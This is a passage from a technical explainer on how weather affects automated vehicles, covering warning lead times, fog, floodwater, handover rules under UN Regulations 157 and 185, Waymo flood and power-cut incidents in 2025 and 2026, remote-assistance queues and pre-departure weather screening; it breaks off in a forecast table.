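Data from weather radar or other vehicles can reach much further than the lorry's own sensors, but it takes time to arrive. In five minutes, the front in the example moves 4.5 km. If a five-minute-old report puts it 10 km ahead of the lorry's present position, the front is actually 5.5 km ahead and reaches the lorry in 125 seconds, when the lorry is still 82 seconds from the exit. At the reported distance, the lorry would have had 227 seconds, 20 more than it needs.

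Software can correct for this if the report includes the time of the measurement and the speed of the front. For a report of age a that places the front at distance D, the true lead time is

L = (D − ua) / (v + u).

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of u. If the front is moving 5 m/s faster than reported, after five minutes it is 1.5 km closer than the corrected position. Storms also turn, split and produce new storms beside them, and no correction for age can account for a storm that formed after the radar scan.

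A vehicle must calculate the age of weather data from when the measurement was made, not from when the message arrived. A radar needs minutes to scan the sky, and the provider then has to process and send the data. A vehicle that checks only whether it received a message in the last minute could be using data that is several minutes older than the message.

### Slow weather and sudden encounters

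Conditions can change suddenly for a vehicle either because the weather itself changes quickly or because the vehicle drives into weather that developed slowly. The speeds and times in this table are rough, typical values, and a particular storm can be faster.

| Condition | Time to develop at one spot | How it meets a vehicle | Earliest useful warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust front | Seconds to a minute or two | A line of wind moving at 10 to 20 m/s | Radar, if the front shows up on it |
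| Dust storm | Seconds to a few minutes | A wall of dust, often carried by a gust front | The sight of the wall by day; radar for the storm behind it |
| Cloudburst | 5 to 15 minutes | A moving storm, or one that forms overhead | Radar, usually minutes ahead |
| Fog bank | Often an hour or more | Almost stationary, so the vehicle drives into it | Visibility sensors; a forecast of a foggy night |
| Black ice | Hours as a road cools, minutes in freezing rain | Stationary, often on a bridge | Road temperature forecasts, often hours ahead |

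A gust front is the leading edge of the cold air that flows out of a thunderstorm. It can run several kilometres ahead of the rain, so a vehicle that relies on rain to recognise the storm can meet the wind first. If the gap is 5 km, the lorry in the example meets the wind almost two minutes before the first drops, and an empty trailer could have tipped over by then.

The same wind can lift loose soil into a dust storm. In daylight, a camera might detect the wall of dust from several kilometres away, but at night the headlights reach only a small part of that distance. A local plume from a ploughed field is even worse because it can cross a road when there is no storm for radar to detect.

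Cloudbursts defeat a different safeguard, the lead time a vehicle gains by reacting before it reaches its limit. The delivery van's monitor reacts at 8 mm an hour, 2 mm an hour below its limit of 10. If its estimate is exact, that margin also provides some lead time. When rain strengthens by 12 mm an hour over an hour, the rate takes ten minutes to climb from 8 to 10. In a cloudburst that goes from nothing to 60 mm an hour in six minutes, it takes 12 seconds. The van needs 80 seconds to decide and park. To get that from the rain rate alone, it would need a margin of more than 13 mm an hour, which is larger than the limit itself, so it would have to start looking for a parking bay before the rain began.

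Fog usually forms slowly enough to forecast, but a car can enter a fog bank in a second. If visibility inside is 60 m, and the car takes 1 second to react and brakes at 3 m/s², it can stop within the distance it can see only if it is travelling at about 16 m/s (58 km/h) or less. A car approaching at 29 m/s needs about 125 m to slow to that speed, so it must recognise the fog at least that far before the edge. Recognising it at 100 m is too late, even though the car only has to slow down, not park or hand over control.

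A bridge may take all evening to cool below freezing, and a road authority with a thermometer can track the drop, but a vehicle goes from wet tarmac to ice in a fraction of a second. The braking distance from 29 m/s is 71 m with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and 429 m with 0.1, a common value for ice. The hours of lead time help the vehicle only if somebody passes the warning on.

### Water that outlasts the rain

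Floodwater lags behind the rain that causes it, which can help or mislead. An underpass with a flat floor of 500 m² might collect water from 20,000 m² of paved streets. If rain falls at 60 mm an hour and the drains can carry away 30 mm an hour, the excess adds 10 m³ of water a minute and raises the level in the underpass by 2 cm a minute. The water is 10 cm deep after five minutes and 30 cm deep after fifteen.

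The heavy rain therefore gives several minutes' warning of the flood to anyone who knows that the underpass collects water. But if the rain stops after 15 minutes, the drains need another 15 minutes to empty the underpass. During that time, a monitor that measured only rain would report that the van was inside its ODD, even though the road ahead was under as much as 30 cm of water.

### San Antonio, 20 April 2026

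On 20 April 2026, San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain, its third-wettest April day on record, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. That averages 4.7 mm an hour over 24 hours, less than half the delivery van's limit. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, both tagged as a "considerable" threat. FOX Weather doesn't give their times, so it is unclear whether either was in effect when Waymo's taxi reached the water.

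The taxi was driving empty at night. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the taxi detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on the 40 mph road but only slowed down. The water swept it off the road and into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that recovering the car took most of the following Friday.

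By Waymo's account, the taxi completed the second of the four steps from changed conditions to safety, detection, but failed at the third, the decision. Waymo describes the defect as a pattern on higher-speed roads, in which the vehicle "may slow but not stop" after detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane. This describes a wrong response rather than a lack of stopping distance. The filing does not give the distance at which the taxi detected the flood, however, so this taxi may have detected the water too late to stop. At 40 mph, a car that takes 2 seconds to decide and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 89 m. The filing also leaves the field for the cause blank, as Waymo's filing on the freeway closures did, so it does not explain why the software behaved this way.

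Slowing down is a reasonable response to a shallow puddle because it reduces spray and the risk of aquaplaning. It helps much less in deep or moving water. A 2.2-tonne car with a floor 4.7 m long and 1.9 m wide floats once the water is about 25 cm above the floor, if little leaks in. At 20 cm, the water carries about four-fifths of the car's weight. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the tyres can then resist a sideways push of up to about 1.6 kN.

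The force of the current follows the same formula as the force of a crosswind, but water is more than 800 times as dense as air. With a coefficient of 1, a current of only 2 m/s against the submerged side of the car produces about 1.9 kN, enough to move it sideways. Neither figure depends on the car's driving speed, so entering such a current slowly does not keep a taxi from being carried away, and it leaves the taxi in the water longer.

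Uncertainty about the depth doesn't justify the decision either. If driving into an impassable flood is a hundred times as harmful as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop whenever its estimated chance of an impassable flood exceeds about 1 per cent. That ratio is only an illustration, and stopping on a 40 mph road risks a collision from behind, but software that has classified water as potentially untraversable has presumably estimated the chance at well above 1 per cent.

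Waymo had already had trouble with floodwater. About two weeks earlier, high water had caught another of its cars at a junction in San Antonio, according to Government Technology. The previous September, Waymos carrying passengers had become stuck during a storm in Phoenix, and the company had stopped its service there for three days.

### Changing the permitted conditions first

On the day of the flood, Waymo changed where and when its taxis could drive. Its Safety Board reviewed the problem on 24 April and decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems (recall 26E026). Waymo says it had applied an interim remedy to every affected vehicle on 20 April. The remedy excluded further operating conditions in which a taxi was more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road.

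The weather-related controls restricted operation at times of higher risk, and the map changes limited where the taxis could go. A Waymo spokesperson told FOX Weather that the measures refined operations during intense rain and limited access to areas where flash flooding might occur. The filing includes no rainfall threshold or list of roads, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the old domain Waymo removed.

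The interim remedy narrowed the ODD without improving how the car drove. It was quick to apply, since a company can change a map and a weather rule in hours, while new driving software takes much longer to write and test. But a taxi that still met deep water on a fast road could respond as the first one had. The remedy therefore protected the vehicle only if a person or system recognised the risk early enough to act before the vehicle reached the water.

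Like SAE International's looser definition of an ODD exit, the new limit depends on a judgement, here about where flood risk is "elevated". If Waymo's controls rated the risk on a street as low, a taxi there could be in water up to its headlights and still be within its approved conditions. A better specification would add a physical limit, such as a ban on driving into water of unknown depth.

Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it reported the recall in early May, and it is unconfirmed whether the company has filed one since. In its 11 May letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the item "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. Waymo did later update its freeway recall report to NHTSA to describe what the new software does.

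The later evidence on the flood recall comes from company statements in the press. When Waymo resumed passenger rides in San Antonio in September, CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that the company had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to changing weather and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route. The article places the recall after the Atlanta flood in May, but Waymo had decided on it in April. Waymo opened the service to all riders in the city on 14 October, and KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) again mentions updates, including the ability to detect floodwater. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the issues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

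These statements mostly emphasise detection, although the taxi in April had detected the water. Better detection could still help, for instance if it let a taxi recognise a flood from further away or judge its depth more accurately. Adjusting the route might well include refusing to enter the water. But none of the reports states plainly that a taxi will now stop in front of water it may not be able to cross, and none includes a test result. The Los Angeles Times reported that several Waymos stalled during heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November, which is another reason to wait for the amended filing before treating the problem as solved.

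### Atlanta, 20 May 2026

The interim remedy had been in place for a month when a storm hit Atlanta on 20 May and an empty Waymo stopped in deep water in Midtown. Waymo said that it had operational protections against flooding, but that the storm came on so quickly that the taxi reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. Claims Journal reports that Waymo uses these alerts to plan its response to floods, and that the company was still working on further software updates.

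Waymo may have had some warning even without an official alert. The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that National Weather Service alerts are "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo says it also monitors forecasts and live weather conditions. The data from those other inputs on 20 May are not public. They may have shown heavy rain but no sign of flooding, or enough to justify a pause that nobody ordered in time.

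Official alerts are a poor trigger to rely on because a long average warning time can include alerts that come too late. If nine alerts come an hour before the flooding and the tenth comes too late to give any warning, the average lead time is still 54 minutes. A fleet that waits for the alert would be unprotected in the tenth storm, which is the fastest. Measuring rain intensity over streets known to flood would often give an earlier signal, but would also cause more needless pauses.

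The same storm caught taxis with passengers in them. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times on a normally 20-minute journey that took two and a half hours. Her taxi first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, where, according to the newspaper, a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, jerked, and stood for five to ten minutes before getting out unaided. Finally, it reached a flooded stretch of road under a bridge. Cars were getting through more easily in the left lane, where the water was shallower, but the taxi took the right lane and got stuck. An agent had to reverse it out again.

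Waymo's explanation about the alert fits the first of these stops much better than the other two. By the time the taxi reached Morehouse College, an agent had already dealt with it in one flood, so the company had known about deep water on the taxi's route for about 15 minutes. That is several times as long as the lorry needed to reach its exit. The agent may have been unable to end the trip, or there may have been no dry place nearby to leave a passenger. But the speed of the storm does not explain why the taxi then entered the next flood without slowing.

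Waymo told the paper that only one vehicle in the city needed recovery and that the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. The company kept its Atlanta service suspended the next day, and that Friday it paused service in four Texas cities because of the forecast.

### Where the two cases went wrong

Judging by Waymo's statements, the empty taxi in San Antonio was roughly a case of failed response, and the one in Atlanta a case of failed warning. Knudsen's journey does not fit this division as neatly.

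| Event | Warning from outside | What the taxi did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, empty taxi | Two flash flood warnings that day, times unknown | Detected the water, slowed and continued | Decision |
| Atlanta, empty taxi in Midtown | No official alert yet, according to Waymo; other inputs unknown | Stopped in deep water | Warning; the onboard steps are unknown |
| Atlanta, church car park | Probably the same | Tried to pull over, into water | Reaching safety |
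| Atlanta, near Morehouse College | The taxi had already been stuck once | Entered at normal speed | Probably detection |
| Atlanta, under the bridge | The taxi had already been stuck twice | Took the deeper lane | Detection of depth, or decision |

The last three rows depend on one passenger's account, and a passenger cannot know what the software detected. A taxi that enters water at normal speed may have failed to detect the water or may have judged it shallow. The church car park is easier to interpret. Looking for a safe place was the right response, but the taxi apparently did not check whether the place was dry. This mistake is likely in a flood because car parks and road edges often lie lower than the middle of the road.

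Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. More lead time would probably have kept the Midtown taxi off the street, and it might have done the same in San Antonio. Once a taxi reaches the water, however, an earlier weather alert no longer helps, and the outcome depends on whether the taxi detects the flood and stops. Waymo's interim remedy addressed the first problem, keeping taxis away from floods, but it concerned higher-speed roads, so it may never have covered a church car park or the streets around a college.

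The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a vehicle would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and the company did not answer. Such a flood can happen with no forecast, no alert and no rain for a sensor to measure, in which case weather controls provide no lead time. The only protection then is for the vehicle to stop when it detects water it may not be able to cross.

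## Handing over or stopping in the middle of a trip

Even with enough lead time, a vehicle has to end the trip safely. A Level 3 car prompts its fallback-ready user to take over, but that person may have been reading a moment earlier. A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to take over, so it must find somewhere to stop, and in bad weather the stopping place can be as dangerous as the road.

### From the request to steady driving

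A Level 3 handover has five steps.

1. The ADS asks the user to take over, usually with a sound and a message.
2. The user looks up at the road.
3. The user's hands return to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
4. The user works out where the car is in its lane, what the traffic is doing and why the system has asked for help.
5. The user's steering and speed settle into normal driving.

The first three steps are quick. In simulators, drivers commonly have their hands on the wheel within about three seconds, though some take much longer. Understanding the scene takes more time. To tell whether a lorry ahead is braking, for example, a driver has to watch the gap for a second or so, and then do the same for the car in the mirror.

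Control settles last because steering depends on feedback. The driver turns the wheel, sees what the car does and corrects it, and small errors grow quickly before the correction. At 100 km/h, a car pointing one degree away from the line of the road drifts sideways by about half a metre a second. A 1.8 m wide car starting in the middle of a 3.5 m lane would reach the lane line in less than two seconds.

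Bad weather mostly affects these last two steps. In fog with 60 m of visibility, a driver at 100 km/h can see only about two seconds of road ahead, so they cannot see a queue 150 m away. Spray may hide the lane lines and the traffic behind. Someone who has driven through ten minutes of rain has had time to adjust their braking and steering, but the user of a Level 3 car has no recent feel for the road surface and takes over on a wet road with dry-road habits.

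### What the experiments measure

Recent experiments measure more than how quickly drivers react. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) tested drivers in nine simulated takeovers, which combined three traffic densities with three side tasks. The researchers measured reaction time, the drivers' own ratings and the objective quality of the takeover separately. This makes sense because a driver can grab the wheel in one second and then swerve. The study also examined how the results depended on drivers' awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity.

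*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) examines the first seconds after drivers resume control, when the researchers expect drivers' mental state to change rapidly and the risk to be higher. The participants sat in the cockpit of a production BYD Han, surrounded by a curved screen. They averaged 3.6 years of driving experience, so the results may not apply to older or more practised drivers.

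*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. Meanwhile, participants did an n-back task, comparing each item in a sequence with the one a set number of places earlier. The car asked them to take over nine times, each time at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into an automated drive.

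Such a short drive poorly represents an hour on the motorway with a Level 3 system that rarely requests a takeover. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) acknowledges that reaction times in its own simulator work may be shorter than on real roads, where automated drives last longer and requests are rarer, and that some participants could roughly predict when the request would come. A simulator crash also has no real consequences, although the researchers thought the participants' quick reactions showed that they took the task seriously.

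The same paper leaves rain, snow and fog to future work, and the nine-scenario experiment, which uses a Delft-style combination of traffic and side tasks, does not vary the weather either. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, cites earlier research on older drivers taking over in bad weather. But the argument that weather lengthens the last two steps still rests more on what the driver has to do than on measurements of the extra time. A manufacturer that timed its takeover requests using fair-weather simulator results would have little reason to think they gave drivers enough time in fog.

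### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which are in effect Level 3 motorway features. It covers passenger vehicles and light vans on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the treaty record (United Nations, 2020). The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments that took effect in January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

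The regulation treats planned and unplanned events differently. A planned event is known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the car will leave the motorway. An unplanned event is not known in advance but is very likely to happen, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or "inclement weather".

| | Planned event | Unplanned event |
|---|---|---|
| When the car must ask | Early enough to stop before the event if the user does nothing | On detecting the event |
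| When it must make the request more insistent | Within 4 seconds | Within 4 seconds |
| When it may start to stop by itself | After 10 seconds at the earliest | After 10 seconds at the earliest |
| Braking during the stop | Normally no more than 4 m/s² | Normally no more than 4 m/s² |

Suppose a user ignores the request and the car keeps its speed *v* for the full ten seconds before braking at 4 m/s². The distance it covers is

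d = 10v + v²/8.

At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), this takes 19 seconds and covers 524 m. For a planned exit, the car must therefore request a handover at least that far ahead, and further if it brakes more gently. On ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², it would need about 1 km.

The same car might detect a fog bank only 100 m away, which it would enter in less than three seconds at 130 km/h. The regulation requires the system to limit its speed to what its sensors and the conditions allow. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² to 58 km/h, holds that speed until the ten seconds are over and then stops at 4 m/s², it comes to rest after 260 m, which is 160 m inside the fog. The regulation allows an immediate stop for severe faults in the vehicle or the system, but bad weather is not a fault, so the car keeps moving in conditions that its makers excluded to give a slow user the full ten seconds to take over.

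For an unplanned event, the timing of a handover request is measured from the moment the system detects the event. A car that drives through fog for 40 seconds before its monitor detects it, and then immediately issues a handover request, meets the timing rule. It would break a separate rule that requires the system to recognise every situation that calls for a handover.

A car that receives a storm report ten minutes ahead could treat the storm as a planned event and ask the driver to take over before the rain begins. This would fit the definition of a planned event, since the car knows about the storm in advance. But the regulation lists bad weather as an example of an unplanned event, so a manufacturer could argue that the car need only react once its own sensors detect rain. The regulation's general requirement of "sufficient time" counts against that reading but does not specify a length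 of time.

Users have to do fairly little to show that they have taken over. When asked to take over, they only need to take hold of the steering wheel while the system confirms that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task. They can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. These checks cover the second and third steps of the handover but don't test whether the user understands the scene.

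When the car issues a takeover request, it must switch off anything unrelated to driving on its own displays. It must also control equipment such as the demister, wipers and lights, so that the user does not take over behind a misted windscreen. Afterwards, the car may help with the steering and gradually reduce that help, but it may not switch automatically to another system that keeps driving or steering continuously.

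If the user does not respond, the car has to choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most, such as the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. A car that cannot change lanes by itself stops in its own lane. The system then switches off, and the car may not move again until someone drives it. This is sensible on a motorway with an unresponsive user, but if water is rising around the car, only the user who did not respond can move it.

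### The newer UN regulation

The United Nations has also drafted Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems in general. The UN forum on vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet binding. The depositary notice, dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), gives the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted under the agreement and take effect at the same time, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

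The regulation covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers must make a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that their system is safe. The adopted version changed the draft's fallback requirements. A proposal from May, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in part of one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". A matching proposal for a separate global technical regulation, also on GlobalAutoRegs, sets the deceleration there at 4 m/s².

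"Mitigated" is a weaker claim than "minimal", and it more accurately describes a car stopped in a motorway lane in fog. The United States has not joined the 1958 agreement, so neither regulation applies to the driverless taxis in San Francisco.

### Where a driverless vehicle can go

A driverless vehicle that meets bad weather can slow down, leave the road, stop in its lane, request help from remote staff or combine these responses. Aurora says its lorries slow down or pull over to a preferred exit or the shoulder, while a trigger in the vehicle prompts a remote assistance specialist to respond. The vehicle often starts moving towards a minimal risk condition at the same time, so it doesn't have to wait in traffic for a reply.

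The company's wind limits, which do not vary with load, leave a margin that gives the vehicle time to do this. Aurora states that at its commercial launch the lorries could drive without a human in sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph (15.6 m/s). That gust speed is less than half the 34.3 m/s that Baker and Soper calculated would overturn a stationary, empty articulated lorry. A lorry that detects a gust just above its limit should therefore have time to leave an exposed bridge before the wind becomes strong enough to tip it.

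Driving on to a better stopping place requires more working equipment than stopping at once. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, a framework for choosing hardware for Level 4 vehicles, treat this as a decision for the design stage. After a fault, the vehicle might have to continue in a degraded way, or it might only have to stop. They combine the contributions *q*ᵢ of overlapping sensors as

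capability = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − qᵢ),

and compare the result, after scaling it against a reference design, with a threshold for each task.

Without the scaling, a camera that contributes 0.8 and a radar that contributes 0.6 give a total of 0.92. If fog cuts the camera's contribution to 0.2, the total falls to 0.68. If driving on requires 0.8 and a simple stop requires 0.6, the vehicle could stop in its lane but not drive to the next exit. These numbers are invented, and Ferreira and Fallahi tested their method only on a synthetic vehicle. They also warn that the formula leaves out causes that affect several sensors at once, which is a serious gap in bad weather. Even so, the example shows that a vehicle may have to stop in a bad place because its makers gave it too little equipment to reach a better one.

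### Fog on a motorway

Stopping in the lane is the worst of the four responses in fog, because the drivers behind find out about the vehicle too late. Suppose visibility is 60 m and the following driver is travelling at 110 km/h, which is too fast but hardly unusual. They need 1.5 seconds to react and then brake at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, they need a distance of

wt + w²/(2b),

where w is the difference in speed between the two vehicles, t the reaction time and b the braking rate.

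| Speed of the driverless vehicle | Distance the driver behind needs | Result with 60 m visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 58 km/h | 39 m | No collision |
| 30 km/h | 75 m | Collision at a speed difference of about 47 km/h |
| Stationary | 124 m | Collision at about 100 km/h |

Slowing down is therefore the right first response, but the driverless vehicle should not slow too much. At 58 km/h, it can just stop within the visible 60 m, and the driver behind can still avoid it. Going slower would reduce the risk of hitting an obstacle ahead but increase the risk of being hit from behind. The vehicle should also start slowing before it enters the fog, while other drivers can still see its brake lights.

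Leaving the motorway removes the danger from behind, but if the next exit is 6 km away, the vehicle would spend more than six minutes in the fog at 58 km/h, outside its ODD. The hard shoulder is much closer, and a vehicle stopped there is out of the traffic, although other drivers may drift onto the shoulder or pull onto it because they can't see either. The shoulder is better than the lane if the vehicle can no longer drive reliably. If it still can, the exit is probably better, particularly for a vehicle with passengers.

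Remote staff can't see further through the fog than the vehicle's cameras. They may know from traffic reports where the fog ends, or that the police have closed the next exit. But if they need a minute to connect and assess the scene, they can't help in the first few seconds, so the vehicle has to slow down before they reply.

### Rising water

In a flood, stopping is the right first response if the vehicle stops before it reaches the water, but the risk grows if the water keeps rising. Suppose the delivery van stops at the water's edge on a slope leading down to an underpass. If the water rises 2 cm a minute, it will be 20 cm deep at the van's front bumper after ten minutes and 60 cm deep after half an hour.

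The van needs to be only 12 m further back to keep its front bumper dry for that half-hour. It can easily reverse that far straight away if the road is empty, but cannot once other cars have queued behind it. A van that detects water ahead should therefore stop well short of it and immediately start looking for higher ground. Height matters more than distance from traffic here, since a lay-by that is a good refuge from fog may be the first place to flood.

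Once a vehicle is in floodwater, slowing down doesn't protect it from a current, and stopping can leave it in rising water. Driving on may take it deeper, while reversing at least returns it to a depth it has already driven through. If the water is moving fast, as it was in San Antonio, all of these may fail.

Remote assistance is more useful in a flood than in fog, because flooding often develops over minutes and a person may know a dry way round. But help has to arrive in time. When a taxi got stuck in the Atlanta flood in May, the first estimate in a notification was that roadside help would take 54 minutes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

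The right instruction for the passenger also depends on why the vehicle stopped. Staying inside is usually good advice in a car stopped among moving traffic, but it could be fatal in rising water because the passenger may be unable to open the doors later. Either the vehicle has to detect why it stopped, or someone has to speak to the passenger soon.

### San Francisco, 18 November 2026

The storm of 18 November 2026 put several driverless taxis in this position. Downtown San Francisco had 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as the city's average of 66 mm for all of November, according to Infobae. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that at least five Waymos had stopped on flooded streets.

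Some of the stopped taxis blocked other traffic. Infobae reports that the one on Oak Street stood in the lane with the shallowest water, the lane other drivers needed most. Engadget describes another in the middle of a flooded pedestrian crossing, with cars driving round it, and a third that sat in the road and told its passenger to stay inside. The shallowest water may well be the safest place for the taxi, but a vehicle that minimises only its own risk can force other drivers into deeper water.

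Infobae reports that one passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, told the San Francisco Chronicle she was trapped in her taxi while other drivers sounded their horns. The taxi had stopped at the flooded junction of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. After half an hour of failed attempts, company staff moved it remotely into the right-hand lane.

This is one passenger's account, and it doesn't establish whether the staff steered the car or gave it a path to follow by itself. The taxi eventually moved, but only into another lane. Most of the half-hour seems to have gone on failed attempts, so a quicker reply to the first request might not have saved much time. The attempts may have failed because the staff couldn't judge the water on their screens, or because the taxi kept rejecting the route they offered.

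Waymo's pause in service, announced that morning, was still in force at 2:30 p.m., according to CBS News. A pause stops new trips, but taxis already on the road still need a route and somewhere to park, and in a flood many of them need these at the same time. Some empty taxis drove to charging stations on Wednesday night, so Waymo evidently thought some streets were fit for empty cars before it resumed carrying passengers on Thursday.

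### When a whole fleet asks at once

A remote team that copes easily on a normal day can be far too small in a storm. Suppose that on a normal day 800 taxis each need help once every ten hours, and each request takes five minutes. The team would get 80 requests an hour, which is 400 minutes of work and would keep about seven people busy. A team of ten would have some time to spare.

Now suppose a cloudburst makes 100 of those taxis ask at once. If each still needs five minutes, the ten staff clear them in ten rounds, and the last taxi is free after 50 minutes. In general, the time to clear the queue is

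T = s × N/k,

rounded up to a whole number of rounds, where N is the number of vehicles, k the number of staff and s the time each request takes. The average taxi is free after 27.5 minutes. If every case took half an hour, as the one at Fell and Masonic did, the last taxi would wait five hours.

A stationary taxi can also lengthen the queue by blocking the street another taxi was using to leave, so that the second taxi needs help too. The blocked street then slows down the crew coming to collect the first.

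Staff can reduce the harm by handling the most urgent requests first. A taxi with a passenger in rising water should come before an empty one on a dry side street, even if the empty taxi's request arrived earlier. One worker can also close a flooded street on the map for the whole fleet, which prevents further requests but does not shorten the existing queue. The most effective remedy is a vehicle that can back away from water and park by itself, because it does not have to wait for staff.

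A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that many automated vehicles can stop at once even without bad weather. A substation fire cut power to more than 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across much of the city, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Waymo had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. That works at one junction, but during the power cut clusters of taxis stood motionless.

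KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes videos of taxis that turned on their hazard lights and stopped abruptly, some before a junction and others in the middle of it. Landymore's *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again* mentions at least five in a single junction. The mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo blamed the failed infrastructure for the gridlock, but said it was committed to making its technology adjust to traffic in such events.

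Human drivers also hesitate at traffic lights that have lost power, but they don't all hesitate in the same way. If 100 drivers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of stopping for too long, about five will do so. When 100 automated taxis running the same software meet the same problem, they may nearly all cope or nearly all stop. If they stop, a remote team sized for five requests could receive nearly 100.

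The comparison with a flood has limits. The streets were dry, so a stopped taxi was in no danger from the road, and a crew could have walked up to it. In a flood, the road may be impassable for both the taxi and the people sent to fetch it. The software also had a rule for dark junctions, so the taxis may have been inside their ODD the whole time.

Remote help may not be enough even on dry roads. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds, traffic and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymos in San Francisco, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Some were stuck so long that their batteries ran out, and roadside crews and tow trucks had to clear them. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports a larger stoppage in April, when at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis halted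 in traffic in a Chinese city. It is therefore realistic to plan for 100 vehicles stopping at once.

After the power cut, Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transport agency, asked how many driverless vehicles it was reasonable to have on city streets at a given time, place and in given weather. The queue formula gives one way to estimate that number. If ten staff need five minutes per vehicle and no vehicle should wait more than ten minutes to be moved, the team can handle 20 simultaneous requests. If a storm is likely to stop one taxi in ten, the operator should have no more than 200 on the road when the storm arrives. If each vehicle took half an hour, the same team could not free any within ten minutes.

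## Why fleets check the weather before departure

In pre-departure screening, the operator compares the forecast with the ODD and decides whether to start, delay, reroute or cancel a mission (one assigned trip, from dispatch to arrival). The vehicle is still at its depot at that point, so it does not have to find a safe place to stop, as it would in a storm. If the operator recognises before departure that a trip would take the vehicle outside its ODD, nobody has to take over in fog, and no taxi has to look for a dry parking place or wait half an hour for remote staff.

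Ordinary hauliers also plan around storms, and Aurora wrote in 2023 that it schedules its hauls for clear conditions in the same way. But an ordinary haulier can send a driver out in doubtful weather and let them judge the conditions on the road. Without a driver, the operator has to make more of that judgement before the lorry leaves.

### Screening a mission step by step

A full check has six steps. Software can do most of the work, but the example below assumes a human dispatcher.

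1. The dispatcher divides the route into points and works out when the vehicle will pass each one. These time windows get wider along the route, because traffic can delay the vehicle.
2. The dispatcher looks up the forecast for each point in its own time window. The weather at the depot at noon is a poor guide to the wind on a bridge 150 miles away at three o'clock.
3. The dispatcher compares each forecast with the ODD limits for that vehicle and its load.
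4. The dispatcher adds a safety margin, because the forecast may be wrong.
5. The dispatcher decides whether to start, delay, reroute or cancel.
6. The dispatcher repeats the check during the mission.

Suppose a driverless lorry is due to leave at noon on a four-hour trip, and its ODD allows gusts of up to 35 mph, the limit Aurora published for its commercial launch. The forecasts in the table are invented. The typical error is the standard deviation of the forecast, and the last column assumes that errors are normally distributed.

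| Point | Time window | Forecast gust | Typical error | Chance of exceeding 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 12:00 | 20 mph | 2 mph | Practically none |
| River bridge | 13:00 to 13:20 | 27 mph | 3 mph | 0.4% |
| Open plain | 14:15 to 15:00 | 31 mph | 4 mph | 16% |
| Destination | 15:50 to 16:50 | 24 mph | 4 mph | 0.3% |

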